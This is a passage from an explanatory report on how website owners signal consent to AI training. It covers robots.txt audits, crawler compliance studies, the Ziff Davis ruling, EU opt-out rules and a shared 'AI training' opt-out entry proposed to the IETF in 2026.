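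This comparison matters for fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. One of the four factors courts weigh is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. Publishers could point to lost readers if people used chatbots in place of newspapers, but that argument would be weaker if people mostly used chatbots to write stories.

The sample supports only tentative conclusions, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. The people in WildChat reached ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, so they were probably more technical than most users, and some may have been testing what the chatbot would refuse. The categories are also coarse. Answering a request for "general information" could draw on years of newspaper reporting, but the request would not count as news. Usage may also have changed since May 2024, particularly as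 chatbots have become better at searching the web.

The paper's authors therefore warn readers not to treat the result as a stronger case for fair use. The comparison also leaves out another possible harm to publishers, the loss of licence fees. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Publishers with such agreements could lose income if developers were free to take their articles without paying, even if no chatbot user ever asked about the news.

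## How websites' wishes should be expressed and honoured

With robots.txt, a website owner decides which crawlers may visit. Longpre and colleagues want owners to decide how their pages may be used instead. An owner could then open a site only to search engines, only to non-commercial AI, or only to AI that credits its sources. They also suggest longer-lasting restrictions, so that a newspaper could hold back its articles while the news is fresh. These instructions would be machine-readable, but much closer than robots.txt to what owners now write in their terms of service.

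The present scheme requires website owners to predict every company that might want their text. Many have instead blocked all crawlers with an asterisk. Others block Common Crawl or the Internet Archive, because AI developers could otherwise get copies of their pages there. Both approaches also shut out people who have nothing to do with commercial AI.

### The cost to archives and researchers

More than 10,000 research articles in a range of fields reportedly cite Common Crawl. Of the audited sites that blocked at least one other organisation on the list, 83.4% also blocked Common Crawl and 32.3% also blocked the Internet Archive. Longpre and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that many owners don't mind archiving. Still, about a third did block the archive, and the audit needed its stored copies to follow eight years of robots.txt files.

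Open Future, a European think tank that promotes shared access to knowledge and culture, replied to the paper within days. It expected less harm to researchers in Europe, where copyright law has an exception for research that neither contracts nor technical measures can override. It added that search engines and web archives have no such protection from blanket blocks. The exception may help researchers less than it seems to, because a page they have the right to copy still won't be in Common Crawl if CCBot didn't crawl it.

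Longpre and colleagues expect small publishers, who are least able to protect themselves, to leave the web or move to closed platforms. Larger publishers may put more pages behind logins and paywalls. Website owners would have less reason to take these steps if they could refuse AI training without blocking other uses.

### Whose wishes count

The person who edits a site's robots.txt file often does not own the site's content. On a forum, the members write the posts and generally hold the copyright in them, but the forum's owner decides which crawlers may copy them. One member of a gardening forum might be glad for her advice to train a chatbot and another might hate the idea, but the owner makes one choice for both. The owner can also sell access to the posts, as Reddit does.

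For much of the text in the audit, the "consent" in the paper's title is the site owner's and not the writer's. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites made up mainly of users' contributions, such as forums, social media and blog hosts, supply about 28% of C4's tokens, give or take 12 percentage points. They acknowledge the problem and say that people rely on robots.txt and terms of service because nothing more practical is available.

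Longpre and colleagues decline to say which signals should be binding. Website owners refuse crawlers for different reasons, including copyright, privacy and the hope of selling the data themselves. They write that some of these reasons may not outweigh a competing right to collect public material for study or other non-commercial purposes. They mention the argument that people, and by extension machines, have a "right to read and learn" from the open web, but do not endorse it.

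### Payment, open access and the commons

Many creators think they should not have to opt out at all. Ed Newton-Rex (2024), a composer who campaigns on AI and copyright, calls opt-out schemes "hugely unfair to creators and rights holders" in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. He writes that rights holders regard unlicensed training as unacceptable. He also argues that opt-outs do not work, because nobody can opt out the copies of their work that other people have posted. Fan and colleagues found copies of *New York Times* articles on sites that allow crawlers, which supports this argument.

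News publishers have been looking for ways to refuse AI crawlers more effectively or to get paid. *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practices* (2025), from the news media standards body IPTC, lists at least ten measures, including labels inside each web page. Brendan Quinn's slides for IPTC (2025) describe services such as TollBit that redirect crawlers to a place where AI companies can buy a licence. These licences can also cover retrieval, which means fetching pages to answer a user's question, and some AI companies pay only for that.

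The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues for open access. Writing on its behalf in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Tori Noble (2026) says that journalists, security researchers and archivists depend on automated access to public pages. EFF accepts that AI crawlers can knock sites offline and that AI answers may reduce publishers' readership. But it objects to giving site owners a veto over lawful uses, because researchers and start-ups that cannot pay would be the first to lose access.

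The audit's figures on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive support this worry about blanket blocks. The worry applies less to a signal that refuses only AI training, since archivists could keep working as before. EFF opposes AI preference signals too, partly because some countries might make them legally binding.

Open Future takes a position between these. In *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, its co-founder Paul Keller (2026) supports machine-readable opt-outs but wants them to state that copyright has limits, so that owners do not discourage lawful uses by libraries and researchers. He is wary of systems that make access conditional on payment. He argues that they turn reading public pages into a commercial transaction and favour organisations with the staff and technology to handle one. He also points out that the site owners who would collect the money often do not hold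 the rights, which is the same problem that forums raise.

### Whether crawlers obey

All of these signals work only if crawler operators choose to check and follow them. Two studies from 2025 measured how often they do. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, Kim and colleagues tested robots.txt files of varying strictness and used Duke University web logs to track how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter files, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

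For *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, Liu and colleagues set up test websites that refused AI crawlers and recorded which crawlers collected pages anyway. Most crawlers run by large AI companies complied, but most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. The team also surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists had never heard of the file or could not edit it on their own sites.

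The first study sounds more pessimistic mainly because it covered all kinds of bots, while the second looked at AI crawlers and separated them by purpose. Both found that large developers' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt, but that compliance was poor among crawlers that fetch pages for AI search and assistants. Longpre and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2024, when publishers accused several developers of ignoring robots.txt. The developers appeared to treat retrieval as separate from training, which site owners might feel violates the spirit of their refusal. Both studies are most informative about crawlers that identify themselves.

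A more recent article, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, and that only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt files. A crawler doesn't need to fetch the file again for every page, so a low share is compatible with regular checking. Here it amounts to 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 per property per day, which is plenty on average. The figure does not show whether the crawlers then followed the instructions, or whether some of them never requested the files.

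### Whether robots.txt binds anyone

In the United States, the latest ruling on this question went against site owners. Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable, sued OpenAI over its use of the company's articles. One claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure and that OpenAI had circumvented them.

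Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, as MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025) reports. In a passage quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog, he reasoned that a measure that controls access makes a visitor do something to get in, such as supply information, whereas a crawler can read the pages simply by ignoring robots.txt.

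Ziff Davis had already asked to add allegations about OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, industry practice and changes to GPTBot. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, refused that too. Robots.txt is a request that does not block crawlers, and more evidence about what OpenAI knew would not have changed that.

The decision is narrow, made by one trial judge under one statute. Stein let other claims proceed, including one about the removal of copyright information. According to the first *Opinion and Order* (2025), the complaint also alleges that training on the articles infringed copyright, a claim the robots.txt ruling does not settle.

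A website's refusal has more legal force in the European Union. EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these opt-outs. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can do so, and its signatories commit to using crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt. Most of the largest American and European developers have signed it.

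The code also covers later versions of the robots.txt standard, if the IETF shows they are workable. Some participants in the IETF's discussions took this as an attempt to turn a technical standard into law beyond Europe, but Keller thinks the text does not support that reading. In December 2025 the European Commission began consulting on which other opt-out methods developers should respect. Keller points out that the Commission's list came from a study published that May and included services that had since closed.

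### The AI Preferences group

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to develop the kind of use-based signal that Longpre and colleagues had called for. The group is writing two documents. One defines the uses a site can allow or refuse, and the other describes how to attach these preferences to web pages, for example through robots.txt. The first document began as a proposal from Open Future, and Keller is one of its editors.

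The group had hoped to finish by August 2025, but its members could not agree on the definitions. Publishers wanted to refuse AI summaries that might replace a visit to their sites but still appear in ordinary search results. AI developers that also run search engines replied that search now relies so heavily on AI that nobody can separate the two. Members also disagreed about a general category covering all automated analysis. Some publishers wanted one because generative AI had arrived before they could refuse it, but opponents feared such a category would restrict legitimate uses.

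By the end of 2025 the group's chairs had cut the draft to two categories: the training of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and something close to traditional search. Alissa Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that members have since largely settled the definition of AI training and provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. They are still arguing about how models that are already trained use pages.

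In September 2025, without waiting for the group, the network company Cloudflare introduced its own signals for search, AI input and AI training. Keller worries that a company that can both define the signals and block crawlers will set the standard in practice, leaving researchers and ordinary users little say.

### One entry to refuse AI training

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared opt-out from AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the proposal and submitted it to the IETF that day. He told the working group that Anthropic had begun to implement it.

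Until now, a site owner who wanted to refuse AI training has had to list crawlers by name:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The new entry names a use in place of the crawlers. This example comes from the proposal:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The owner here refuses AI training on the whole site except the press kit. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new commands to robots.txt and uses the usual rules for matching page addresses. The working group's draft would instead add a new type of line, "Content-Usage". Sasson (2026) writes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software ignores lines it does not recognise. Cooper thinks the main advantage of Kelley's version is that many existing crawlers could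 read it sooner.

The entry would fix several of the problems that the audit found in 2024. Website owners would no longer have to keep track of new crawlers or know the current name of Anthropic's crawler. They could also refuse AI training without blocking archives and search engines.

It does less about the companies that website owners most often forget to block, such as Meta and Cohere. Cohere was not part of the announcement. Abu-Fadel reports that Meta has not committed to the entry, although a Meta spokesperson said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to state their preferences.

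A website owner could now admit Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, for researchers and still refuse training, but this works only if developers check for the refusal before training on Common Crawl's copies. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, told reporters that the four companies have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or text bought from other scrapers. He called the entry "window dressing" but acknowledged that it gives publishers one more tool.

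The entry would not resolve conflicts between robots.txt and terms of service either. An owner whose terms forbid AI training must still add the entry. Even a block on all crawlers does not count because, according to Sasson, an asterisk never matches the new name. The entry also does not distinguish between a university's model and a company's, so owners still can't allow only non-commercial AI, an option Longpre and colleagues had proposed.

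### Different dates and meanings

The companies have not agreed on when to start or on exactly what the entry covers. The details below come mainly from Rijo (2026), *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

| Company | Start | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work has begun; no date given | AI training |
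| Google | Early 2027 | AI training, and Gemini answers that draw on web pages |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | AI training; a separate preference covers retrieval |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | AI training; its existing crawler controls remain |

An owner who adds the entry will therefore also keep the site out of some of Google's AI answers, but must make a separate choice at Microsoft. The entry does not affect a site's ranking in either company's search results. Microsoft is also retiring its older opt-out labels, NoArchive and NoCache. Rijo and Sasson give the date as 1 March 2027 and Abu-Fadel as 1 February. Owners who rely on those labels will lose their opt-out at Microsoft unless they switch.

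Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, stresses that the proposal has no formal standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 a year, and the working group has not adopted this one. She expects it could become the standard in practice anyway, because the largest search and AI companies support it. These companies backed it before the IETF had reviewed it, which Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, called "the antithesis" of how standards should develop. He also objects that the proposal treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. As of 10 November, the IETF had not approved it.

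Cooper also criticises Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, for not giving sites an equally simple way to accept search while refusing training. She notes that the industry's attention has moved from training to retrieval, which the shared entry does not cover. Kim, Liu and their colleagues found the poorest compliance among retrieval crawlers, so a new signal for retrieval would achieve little unless those crawlers' operators began to check robots.txt.
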